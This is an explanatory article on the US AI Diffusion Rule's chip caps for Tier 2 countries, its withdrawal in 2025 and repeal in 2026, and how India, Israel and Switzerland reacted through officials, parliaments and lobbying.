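# How India, Israel, Switzerland and other Tier 2 countries responded to the AI Diffusion Rule

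## What the rule would have limited, and how it ended

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that would have limited how many advanced artificial intelligence chips most of the world could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, in the final week of the Biden administration. It covered the most powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip used to train and run most AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, so limiting American exports comes close to limiting supply. The rule sorted countries into three groups and would have capped chip sales to the middle one, which included India, Israel and Switzerland, all friendly to the United States. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration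 announced that it would withdraw the rule, and the caps never took effect.

The rule would have sharply changed the controls on the three countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had required licences for exports to China, to other countries under American arms embargoes and to a further set that BIS considered risky. It left out countries that BIS also classed as close partners, in groups A:5 and A:6. India and Switzerland belong to A:5 and Israel to A:6, so an ordinary buyer in any of them could order Nvidia's best chips without a licence. The new rule required licences for exports to every country, with exemptions.

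### Why BIS wanted to control sales to friends

BIS worried that chips sold to friendly countries could be diverted, because a buyer in an uncontrolled country could resell them to a Chinese company or let one use them. It also worried that companies would build the largest AI data centres abroad, where Washington had less control over their security and their customers. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's formal name, emphasises how the most capable models might be misused, for example to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction or to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In the same preamble, BIS expects large benefits from these models when "validated entities operating under secure conditions" hold them.

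The detailed conditions closely match the two worries. A company seeking approval for a data centre in a single country had to explain how it would verify that its chips had stayed there, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Approved companies also needed BIS's permission to train the most powerful closed models (those whose makers keep the trained parameters private) outside the United States and its 18 favoured partners.

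### The three tiers

Those 18 partners soon became known as Tier 1. Ten were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Tier 3 was Macau plus the countries under American arms embargoes, and the rule barred them almost completely. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All other countries were in Tier 2.

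The regulation did not list the Tier 2 countries, because the tier consisted of all those left over from the other groups, and reports disagree about how many there were. Subtracting the United States, the 17 Tier 1 partners that are UN members (Taiwan is not) and the 22 embargoed countries from the 193 UN members leaves 153, which is consistent with reports of about 150. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), an entry in a database of technology regulation, gives approximately 120, as many news reports did, but that number does not follow from the rule's own lists.

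The limits would have depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its chips went. A Swiss bank's data centre in Frankfurt would not have qualified for the Tier 1 exemption, because the bank is headquartered in Switzerland.

BIS described Tier 1 only in general terms, as partners with safeguards against diversion and shared security interests. For Tier 3, it reused the existing embargo list. It did not explain why any particular country was in or out of Tier 1, and Israeli and Swiss protests would focus on their placement in Tier 2.

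### How the rule measured computing power

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP) rather than in numbers of chips. A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length offsets the higher speed of chips on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

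BIS (2025) set the country cap at 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The conversion is then one division:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

A newer chip uses up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, comes to about 36,000 TPP, so the same cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of them. Figures near 17,000 later circulated in India and Switzerland. They would correspond to a chip of about 46,500 TPP, or nearly three H100s, but they are also very close to a third of 50,000, the H100 figure spread evenly over three years. The meaning of a quoted number therefore depends on which chip and which period it refers to. Because the cap limited total computing power, a country buying newer chips would have received fewer of them but the same computing power.

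### The ways to obtain chips

The country cap got most of the attention, but it was one of several routes, and some of the others were much wider.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | Buyers in a Tier 2 country, by licence | 790 million per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Country cap after an agreement between governments | The same buyers | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
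| Small-order exception | Any buyer outside Tier 3, without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| National validated end user | An approved company, for one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company based in the United States or Tier 1 | 7% of the company's total in any one Tier 2 country | Depends on the company |

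Under the country cap, BIS would have presumed approval for each licence application until the country's licensed total reached 790 million TPP, and refused applications after that, in effect first come, first served. Chips delivered before 2025 would not have counted towards the cap. A government that gave assurances to Washington could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%, but the regulation's list of such countries was blank.

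The small-order exception was for universities, startups and ordinary companies. *New BIS License Type C75*, a US government notice to exporters, describes the exception's limit as far below what training the most advanced models requires. The buyer had to certify that it was within its yearly allowance, and the seller could not go through a distributor. BIS also counted the allowance against the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. But these chips did not count toward the country cap. Thirty unrelated buyers, each taking the full allowance, would have imported about as much in one year as the cap permitted in three.

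Validated end users were companies that BIS had approved in advance. Firms based in Tier 2 countries, such as an Indian data centre operator, could apply for the national version of this status. Each company's allowance was set to rise almost every quarter, passing 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and reaching about 320,000 in 2027, and it didn't count against the country's cap. A single approved Indian company could therefore eventually have held more than six times as much computing power as the cap allowed all of India's licensed buyers together.

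To get approval, the company had to meet a long list of conditions. It needed security certified to a standard that the US government uses for its own sensitive cloud systems. The rule even forbade windows in server core areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Applicants had to provide a list of current and potential customers and show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. The company's own government also needed an arrangement with Washington. Either side could cancel that arrangement, which would put the approval at risk.

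Universal status was meant for firms such as the big American cloud companies. One approval covered data centres in every country outside Tier 3, but the company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. American firms also had to keep at least half in the United States. Because the 7% limit was a share of the company's own total, larger companies could place more in each country. A company that owned a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in Israel, more than Israel's entire country cap.

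Together, these routes make the cap seem looser than the figure of 50,000 chips suggests. A country with many small buyers and a willing American cloud provider might never have reached it. The cap would mainly have constrained a government or local company that wanted its own large cluster, because any chips beyond the cap would have needed an approval that BIS could refuse.

### Withdrawal in May 2025, repeal in November 2026

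The rule took legal effect on the day BIS issued it, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, or 15 January 2026 for certain provisions, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

BIS justified ending the rule by saying it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The downgraded countries had been saying more or less the same thing about the damage to relations. Critics had also warned that the caps would help Chinese chipmakers. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that the announcement came amid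 protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

A press release does not repeal a regulation, so the AI Diffusion Rule remained formally in place for eighteen months while BIS declined to enforce it. Companies had to judge how much risk they ran by ignoring it. Exporters were also unsure about controls that nobody had meant to drop. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes an older requirement that covered chip sales to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever the buyer was located. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and exporters asked BIS whether it still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

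BIS adjusted its treatment of one country at a time rather than issuing the promised replacement as a single new system. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, including Nvidia's H200. Chips that the Biden administration would have rationed to Switzerland could now go to China with a licence. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* shows that by August 2026 the regulations also named particular buyers in the United Arab Emirates who could receive advanced chips without a licence.

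BIS completed the withdrawal on 19 November 2026 with a new interim final rule, which took effect the day it was published in the Federal Register. According to Morrison Foerster, it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It keeps an exception for chip manufacturing and still applies American controls worldwide to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

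### What controls chip sales to these countries now

As of December 2026 there is no country cap and no worldwide licence requirement. The November rule restores the earlier licence requirements for embargoed and risky countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It exempts buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) had forecast that the concerns behind the Biden rule would still motivate Trump officials. That was right about diversion, but the new rule restricts a short list of suspect countries, whereas the Biden rule set limits for nearly every country.

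India, Israel and Switzerland are not on that list. The restored requirements are the earlier ones, which did not cover the close-partner groups, so an ordinary buyer in any of the three countries should again need no licence.

Companies in Tier 2 countries can still face restrictions if they do business with Chinese customers. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by remotely using chips in data centres in third countries. This had been possible because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s)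 to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. An Indian cloud company can therefore buy as many chips as it can pay for, but if it plans to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese firm, a supplier that knows this must first apply to BIS for a licence. Data centres that already provided more than the threshold to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain their own licence.

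## India: official caution, industry alarm and a request for equal treatment

India had reason to expect a place in Tier 1. On 6 January 2025, a week before BIS issued the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, in New Delhi. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2025), the two men had driven joint projects under the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technologies (iCET), which Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched in 2022. India also belongs to the Quad, a security grouping with the United States, Australia and Japan. The columnist T.K. Arun noted that India was the only Quad member outside Tier 1.

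Outside analysts mostly attributed India's ranking to its ties with Russia. Arun mentions the two countries' joint arms production. Hsiao's *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties* cites Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, on reports that Indian companies supported Russia during the war in Ukraine. Jones also doubted that India could yet handle sensitive technology as well as some top-tier countries, though he considered the ranking temporary.

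### First reactions

The Indian government said little about the rule, and most of its comments came from unnamed officials. On 16 January, officials told the news agency PTI that several ministries, including those for commerce and IT, were examining the rule. "We are evaluating the impact," they said, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). Another unnamed official told the Economic Times that the IT ministry and Doval's office had already assessed the implications and would raise the matter through iCET. "It's not an immediate crisis," the official added, in remarks also reported in Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* The foreign ministry and Nasscom, the main association of Indian software firms, do not seem to have commented publicly.

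Ministers avoided the subject on the record. On 7 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the upper house of parliament a long written answer about India's AI hardware, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), which did not mention the American rule. On 12 March two MPs, Praniti Shinde and Kalyan Kale, asked whether the government had assessed how American restrictions would affect the supply and cost of GPUs in India. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied with figures on subsidised GPUs, the terms of chip design grants and the attendance at AI summits. His reply, the ministry's *एआई चिपों पर अमरीकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2025) ("Impact of US export restrictions on AI chips"), contains no assessment. If the Economic Times's official was right, an assessment existed and the ministry chose not to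 publish it.

The public warnings came from the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), though its president, Ashok Chandak, was less alarmed than the headlines about him suggested. In CIO Insider's *India's AI hardware plans Could be Challenged by Planned Ban* (2025), he expected little effect in the short term. He worried that Indian firms might have to delay or shrink AI data centres with several hundred thousand GPUs while global competitors pulled ahead. He also thought India had a good chance of winning approvals, because it did not re-export advanced chips and because Nvidia and AMD had significant design centres there.

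Chandak sounds more pessimistic in India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports*. He predicts that the limit "would soon become a deterrent" and says the IT ministry had already received one representation on the subject. But the limit he describes, 100,000 GPUs for 2025 rising to 320,000 for 2027, was the allowance for a single approved company. He seems to have mistaken it for India's total.

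Some press reports also misread the rule. CIO Insider understated the allowance, reporting that companies in India's group could import fewer than 1,700 GPUs a year, when that was only the amount they could import without a licence. Outlook Business overstated it by describing the three-year cap of 50,000 GPUs as an annual one, which would have tripled it.

The companies with the most to lose were quieter. Outlook Business listed Reliance Industries, Tata Communications and the data centre firms Yotta and E2E Networks as likely to suffer under the rule, but quoted none of them.

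### Would the cap have limited India?

India started with little computing power. Industry sources in Hsiao's article put it at the equivalent of about 25,000 advanced GPUs in January 2025. Under the cap, licensed buyers could have added up to twice that by the end of 2027.

The government's own programme would have fitted comfortably within the cap. The IndiaAI Mission, launched in March 2024 to provide subsidised computing power to startups and researchers, had a target of 10,000 GPUs. The government invites cloud companies to offer GPUs at agreed hourly prices and subsidises up to 40% of the cost, though reports often describe it as buying the GPUs. By Vaishnaw's February count, bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs and installed 14,461. The remaining 4,200 or so would have used roughly 8% of the cap if all were H100s.

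The programme then grew quickly, passing 34,000 GPUs in May 2025, according to Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). In March 2026 Prasada told parliament that the figure was 38,231, the news agency IANS reported. Even if suppliers had imported all of the roughly 24,000 GPUs added since February 2025 under licence, and each had the power of an H100, they would have used only about half the cap. Some of the GPUs would not have needed a licence. Ten bidders had qualified by February 2025, and if they were unrelated companies, the small-order exception would have allowed them 17,000 H100-equivalents a year in total. A few large suppliers would probably have used up their allowances well before the others, so the exception would have covered fewer GPUs in practice.

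Private demand is harder to fit under the cap. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, estimated in Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) that India was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year, worth about $2 billion. If all of these were H100s and counted towards the cap, India would have reached it between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027. If they were B200s, which count for more than two H100s each, India would have reached it in about a year. Gupta's figures imply a price of $80,000 to $100,000 per GPU, which suggests that many were newer chips or that he was including servers.

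The biggest plans went well beyond this. Reliance and Nvidia intended to build a 1-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site could hold half a million GPUs. That is at least ten times the country cap and more than the 320,000 H100-equivalents that an approved Indian company could have held in 2027. Reliance might not have filled the site by then, but it would still have had to plan around a US limit.

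So the cap would probably have become a real constraint in 2026 or 2027 unless India's large operators became validated end users, whose chips did not count towards it. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, an analysis for the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, called this status the "cornerstone" of India's access. They calculated that one Indian company could eventually have built a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known. But they thought it implausible that any Indian applicant would succeed unless the Indian government gave assurances to the US government, and they expected smaller data centre operators to struggle with the security standards. They added that companies that qualified would have tied themselves to American suppliers, making a later switch to Chinese hardware costly.

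After the withdrawal, the Takshashila Institution was more dismissive of the cap. Its *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* argues that India could have obtained all the chips it wanted for the next few years. This seems too confident, because the largest orders would have depended on approvals that BIS could refuse. The paper is more concerned about the many engineering offices that multinational companies run in India. If those offices could not get chips once the country reached its cap, it argues, their work and talent might move to Tier 1 countries. The two claims are in some tension, because the offices would lose access only if India's demand reached the cap.

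A columnist in Business Standard thought that people were exaggerating India's place in AI. The columnist pointed out that India had built software exports of $163 billion a year in three decades with almost no role in developing the hardware. This is a fair reason not to worry about who designs the chips, but it is less reassuring about a cap on their supply, since nobody was rationing the ordinary Intel processors that Indian programmers used.

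### The request for equal treatment

The change of administration in Washington gave India a new channel for its concerns. On 13 February 2025 Modi met President Trump at the White House, and they launched TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), in effect the successor to iCET. They promised a joint roadmap that would, among other aims, speed up the building of American-origin AI infrastructure in India, partly by improving market access. The AI Diffusion Rule was still due to apply from May, and its 7% limit would have restricted how much American cloud companies could build in India.

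*The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarises a meeting that the think tank Carnegie India held on 10 April 2025 with Indian and US officials, as well as companies, lawyers and researchers. It reports that the predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back both the building of American data centres and the development of AI models in the country.

An executive from an American chip company told the meeting that India would soon exceed the cap. The executive said buyers increasingly wanted next-generation chips, and the cap would allow only about 17,000 of them. The 7% limit could also affect the investment plans of American cloud companies that already had a large presence in India. Microsoft had just announced a $3 billion investment there, according to KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India's AI & Tech Growth* (2025). A chip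 seller gains from looser limits, but the executive's prediction is consistent with Gupta's import figures.

Chaudhuri and Mohanty accept the rule's purpose of preventing chip smuggling, but recommend simplifying its requirements and basing caps on a country's population, use of AI and friendliness to the United States. The population argument is strong because BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same basic cap, which comes to one H100-equivalent for every 28,000 Indians and one for every 180 Swiss. Both writers are think-tank researchers, however, and the Indian government did not publicly adopt their recommendations.

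The closest thing to an official request was a PTI report on 27 April, again citing anonymous sources, that India was likely to use trade talks with Washington to seek the same access to critical technologies as Australia, Britain and Japan. OrissaPOST's *India may seek parity with US on tech access* (2025), which carries the PTI story, does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule. But all three countries were in Tier 1, so equal treatment on AI chips would have meant no cap. India also wanted access to much more than chips, including telecom equipment, biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and quantum computing. The commerce ministry, which led the talks, declined to comment.

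Ajay Srivastava, founder of the Indian trade think tank GTRI, doubted that Washington would agree to full parity. He expected American officials to object to India's export controls, its cybersecurity standards and its military ties with Russia, and to offer something narrower, such as licences for particular projects.

The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal sixteen days after the PTI report. There is little sign that India's request caused this, if India had made it by then. The rule affected dozens of other countries, and American companies had been complaining since January.

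### After the withdrawal

Indian cloud companies welcomed the US decision to drop the rule. Piyush Somani, who heads the cloud company ESDS and an industry council, said that India's demand for AI had grown more than fivefold in 18 months and that the country needed immediate access to advanced chips, according to India Business and Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms*. But *From Diffusion to Discretion*, from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, warns that Washington could drop the tiers and still attach conditions that vary with its relations with each country.

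In July, the MP Asaduddin Owaisi questioned the IT ministry about the American rules in the lower house (Lok Sabha question 585). He asked whether the government knew that the rules placed India in Tier 2, what effect they were likely to have, whether India had approached the United States for reclassification or an exemption, and how the government would keep the rules from obstructing its AI plans.

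Prasada answered all four parts together on 23 July 2025. In the ministry's *कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता हार्डवेयर निर्यात पर अमेरिकी निबंधनों का प्रभाव* (2025) ("Impact of American restrictions on AI hardware exports"), he states that the US Commerce Department issued the rule in January and rescinded it on 13 May. The rest describes India's technology industry and the IndiaAI Mission. He does not say whether India had approached Washington, so the anonymous reports of January and April remain the main evidence that it meant to. In March 2026 another MP, Neeraj Maurya, asked whether the government had assessed the effect of American export restrictions on the supply and cost of GPUs. Prasada's reply, the ministry's *देश के विकास पर अमेरिकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* (2026) ("Impact of US export restrictions on the country's development"), again contains no assessment.

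In February 2026 India and the United States announced a framework for an interim trade agreement, in which they undertake to "significantly increase trade in technology products, including Graphics Processing Units". This sentence directly follows India's stated intention to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, so it looks more like a sales target than a guarantee of supply. The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) also commits the two countries to cooperate on export controls, without giving details. It does not mention parity with Australia, Britain or Japan. The only specific promise about licensing came from India, which agreed to remove import licensing procedures that delay or limit sales of American computing and telecoms equipment.

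By then Indian companies could already buy Nvidia's and AMD's chips freely. Manish Rawat, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, told Business Today that the statement was meant to reassure investors and was not legally binding. Later in 2026 the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, met an American official to discuss supply chains, including semiconductor manufacturing, critical minerals and AI adoption. Asked afterwards about AI, he said the Americans had assured India they would not cut off technology once they had provided it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. A future administration could still decide to cut it off.

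## Israel and Switzerland: protests over rank and lobbying in Washington

Israel and Switzerland complained sooner and more openly than India. Israeli officials faced questions about the rule in parliament two days after BIS issued it, and Switzerland's economics minister criticised it in a Sunday newspaper before the end of January. Both governments then asked Washington to lift the limits on them, and the Swiss hired lobbyists.

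### The Knesset hearing

A subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, met on 15 January 2025 to discuss why the country was falling behind in AI. Members had requested the session well before Washington announced the rule, but they spent much of it discussing the rule. The chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, said the rule signalled that Israel was not an American ally of the highest rank in AI, according to the transcript, *פרוטוקול מס' 9* (2025) ("Protocol No. 9"). She pointed out more than once that Yemen was in the same group.

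Others at the hearing were just as offended. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant who briefed the members, said Israel was good enough to buy F-35 fighter jets but apparently not GPUs. Ariel Sobelman of the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank, objected to the Hebrew press translating "tier" as "circle" because he thought it made second place sound better than it was.

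The officials were calmer about the number of chips. Ziv Katzir, who ran the national AI programme, said that his team had feared on the first morning that the rule would bring Israel's tech industry to a halt, but had since concluded that it would not. He estimated that 50,000 new-generation chips a year was eight to ten times what Israel used. He was, however, very worried about the group of countries in which Washington had put Israel.

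Katzir's comparison overstated how much room the cap left Israel, because the cap allowed 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, not each year. His ratio implies that Israel used 5,000 to 6,250 chips a year. At that rate, Israel would have used between 15,000 and 19,000 from 2025 through 2027, about a third of the cap.

His conclusion mostly holds after the correction. If demand had doubled each year from that starting point, Israel would have needed 35,000 to 44,000 chips by the end of 2027, still within the cap. If it had tripled each year, Israel would have needed at least 65,000, which would have exceeded the cap. The cap allowed only about 22,000 of the newer B200 chips, enough for flat demand but not for doubling. Katzir's estimate of current use was also rough. Eliabayev told the same hearing that nobody knew how many GPUs Israel had, since nobody had ever needed to count them.

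The government's own plans were modest. It had been trying for years to build a national supercomputer, which Katzir said would have about 2,000 chips, probably of Nvidia's B generation. He told the members that the rule put no limit on it, which isn't quite right. A purchase of 2,000 B200s is equivalent to about 4,600 H100s, more than one buyer could import in a year without a licence, though it would have used only 9% of the country cap.

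Sobelman wanted a far larger supercomputer than the planned one, costing about 4 billion shekels instead of about 290 million. The subcommittee adopted his target, which it put at 304.6 million TPP. That is about 19,000 H100s, or 39% of the cap, so even the machine that the government's critics wanted would have been well under the limit.

### Early purchases for the military

Elad Dvir, head of the defence ministry's AI branch, told the hearing that the ministry would bring forward chip purchases planned for 2026 and 2027. He did not say how many chips it would buy early. The ministry had 120 days before companies had to comply with the rule.

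Dvir did not expect the military to run out of chips. He said neither the ministry nor the country came anywhere near the limits, which he found "less worrying" than having to explain to the Americans everything the ministry did with the chips. He hoped that existing talks with Washington on military AI might get Israel into Tier 1, or at least lead to an exemption for defence.

Calcalist's *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips* makes Dvir sound gloomier than the transcript does, quoting him as saying, "We are gradually losing our security independence." In the transcript, Farkash-Hacohen says that the rule takes Israel further from military technological independence, and Dvir agrees.

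At the end of the session, Farkash-Hacohen called on the government to get Israel into Tier 1 by the end of 2026, a deadline Sobelman had proposed. She also asked for a fallback plan in case the rule took effect unchanged. Yosef Gedalyahu of the innovation ministry said contacts in Washington had already begun, with the aim of moving Israel into the exempt group.

### Why Israelis thought they were in Tier 2

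The usual explanation in Israel for its Tier 2 rank was that the country had never finished its talks with Washington about protecting sensitive technology. When President Biden visited in July 2022, the two governments agreed to cooperate more closely on technology. Farkash-Hacohen, then the minister responsible, helped set up a joint working group called Trusted Technologies to address American fears that technology would leak from Israel to hostile countries.

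Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*, published on 12 February 2025, reports a belief that Israel received its ranking because it had not adopted the rules Washington had wanted since 2021 to prevent leaks to China. The Israeli government fell before it could sign an agreement, and according to Globes its successor did not make the matter a high priority.

Farkash-Hacohen, who had launched the working group, said at the hearing that it had more or less dissolved, and that Israel might have been in a different tier if the group had finished its work. But Yoav Zaks of Israel's National Security Council said that the group still existed. He said it had been active until around the American election in November 2024, and that Israel was trying to preserve it under the new administration.

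The United States never confirmed this explanation. Globes also reports a belief that weak laws against leaks were the common factor among Israel, Switzerland, Austria, Poland, Greece and other Tier 2 countries. Including EU countries makes the theory less convincing, because all EU members share a single regulation on exports of sensitive technology and ten of them were in Tier 1. Sobelman treated technological trust as only one factor. He thought American officials had also noticed Israel's decline in international AI rankings and considered the country less of an asset. He said economic size could not fully explain the decision, because New Zealand was in Tier 1 with an economy half as large as Israel's.

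Some Israelis thought the ranking was unfair whatever the reason for it. Nvidia develops some of its technology in Israel and bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox. Intel bought Habana Labs, an Israeli AI chip company. Ynet's *Left out of the future* argues that these ties make Israel integral to America's technological lead. Eliabayev suggested asking the American companies to pressure Washington, since Israelis were helping to develop chips that they might not be allowed to buy.

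### Netanyahu's request for a waiver

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, in Washington on 7 February 2025 and asked for a waiver, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver*. An American source told Axios that Lutnick had discussed the issue but made no promises. A senior Trump administration official said, "We can't start making exceptions right now," citing national security.

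Netanyahu gave a more hopeful account. Three days after the meeting he said of the Americans and the waiver, "They plan doing it," Globes reported. No American official said so publicly. Globes took it as a bad sign that Netanyahu had raised the issue with Lutnick and not with Trump, whom he also met on the trip, but Lutnick was the obvious person to ask because the Commerce Department writes the export controls. Globes more plausibly predicted that Washington would want something in return, perhaps Israeli rules against leaks to China or even a wider Middle East agreement.

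Axios judged that the immediate harm to Israel was mostly to its reputation. Globes expected most Israeli companies and institutions to stay below the 1,700-chip threshold and need no licence. It was more worried that the limits on American cloud companies would discourage them from building data centres in Israel. It also reported that ministries feared entrepreneurs would start their AI companies in exempt countries instead. The 7% limit would still have left the largest cloud companies plenty of room to build in Israel.

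Israel regained free access along with everyone else when the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal in May. There is no sign that Netanyahu's request influenced the decision. Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich praised the change and said it would help Israel remain a key economic partner of the United States, Israel National News reported. The subcommittee's December 2026 deadline for joining Tier 1 has now arrived, but the tier no longer exists.

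### Switzerland asks for reasons

In an interview with the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag in late January 2025, Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, called the American ranking "difficult to understand" and said that Switzerland first needed to learn the reasons for it. "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" he asked, as translated in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. He also argued that the restriction would hurt the United States itself, because the federal technology institute ETH uses the chips for research that benefits Americans. He was already in contact with Washington to try to overturn the decision, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* newsletter of 27 January.

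When the newspaper asked Parmelin whether the Americans had first listed Switzerland as a trusted country and then removed it, he avoided the question, according to Digitec, a Swiss electronics retailer that also publishes technology news.

The loudest complaint about the number of chips came from CH++, a Swiss association that promotes science and technology. Its paper *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* converts the cap into about 16,500 modern chips a year. That is roughly a third of the three-year cap of 50,000 H100s, so CH++ was counting H100s rather than chips of the newest generation. Swissinfo left out "per year" and reported 16,500 as the total for 2025 to 2027, which made the cap look three times as tight as it was.

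CH++ calculated that if Switzerland's 20 largest companies used 500 GPUs each, they would take up 60% of a year's quota. This would be true only if each company bought 500 new GPUs every year and they all counted towards the cap. But a company buying 500 H100s would have been well within the small-order exception, which CH++ does not mention, so its chips would not have counted. CH++ also overstated Switzerland's isolation by saying that almost all other European countries were in Tier 1, when only ten of the EU's 27 members were.

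Researchers had a stronger case, because a supercomputer needs thousands of chips at once. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each about as powerful as an H100. BIS would not have counted them, since they arrived before 2025, but replacing them one for one with B200s would have used about half the Swiss cap. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, associate director of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, told Swissinfo that Alps had enough chips for the time being, but that an upgrade between 2028 and 2032 might suffer if the restrictions persisted. The cap ran only to the end of 2027, so any effect on that upgrade depended on limits that BIS had not yet set.

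Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, said his colleagues were already estimating how many chips they would need over the next five years, but that planning was impossible if they could not tell whether their orders would go through. He expected more efficient models, such as the one the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released, to increase demand for chips by making AI cheaper.

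Rahul Sahgal, who heads the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, warned that the rule could damage trade relations. Many American companies run research centres in Switzerland, and he thought they might invest less there if Swiss research institutions could not get chips. His argument, like Parmelin's and the Israeli complaint about Nvidia, was that the rule would hurt places where American companies do some of their own research.

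### SECO hires a lobbying firm

On 5 March 2025 the head of export control at the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) signed a contract with the American law firm Akin Gump. The firm included the contract in the disclosure that US law requires for lobbying on behalf of foreign governments (Akin Gump, 2025). SECO agreed to pay $30,000 a month for the firm to lobby the US government to make Switzerland a "Tier 1" country. The firm would advise on which officials and members of Congress to approach, meet them with or without Swiss officials, prepare talking points and draft formal comments on the rule.

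The Swiss public learned of the contract a month later, when Tamedia newspapers reported it and SECO confirmed it. By then President Trump had announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* cites the Tamedia papers as saying that the contract also covered lobbying against the tariff. However, the monthly fee was for lobbying on chip access, and the contract mentions tariffs only as an example of separate legal advice, which Akin Gump would bill by the hour at a 20% discount.

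When the news broke, SECO's director, Helene Budliger Artieda, was in Washington for the second time in about two weeks, preparing a visit by Parmelin and the Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter. SECO would not tell reporters whom she was meeting or whether she was making progress, so it is hard to tell how much time she spent on chips.

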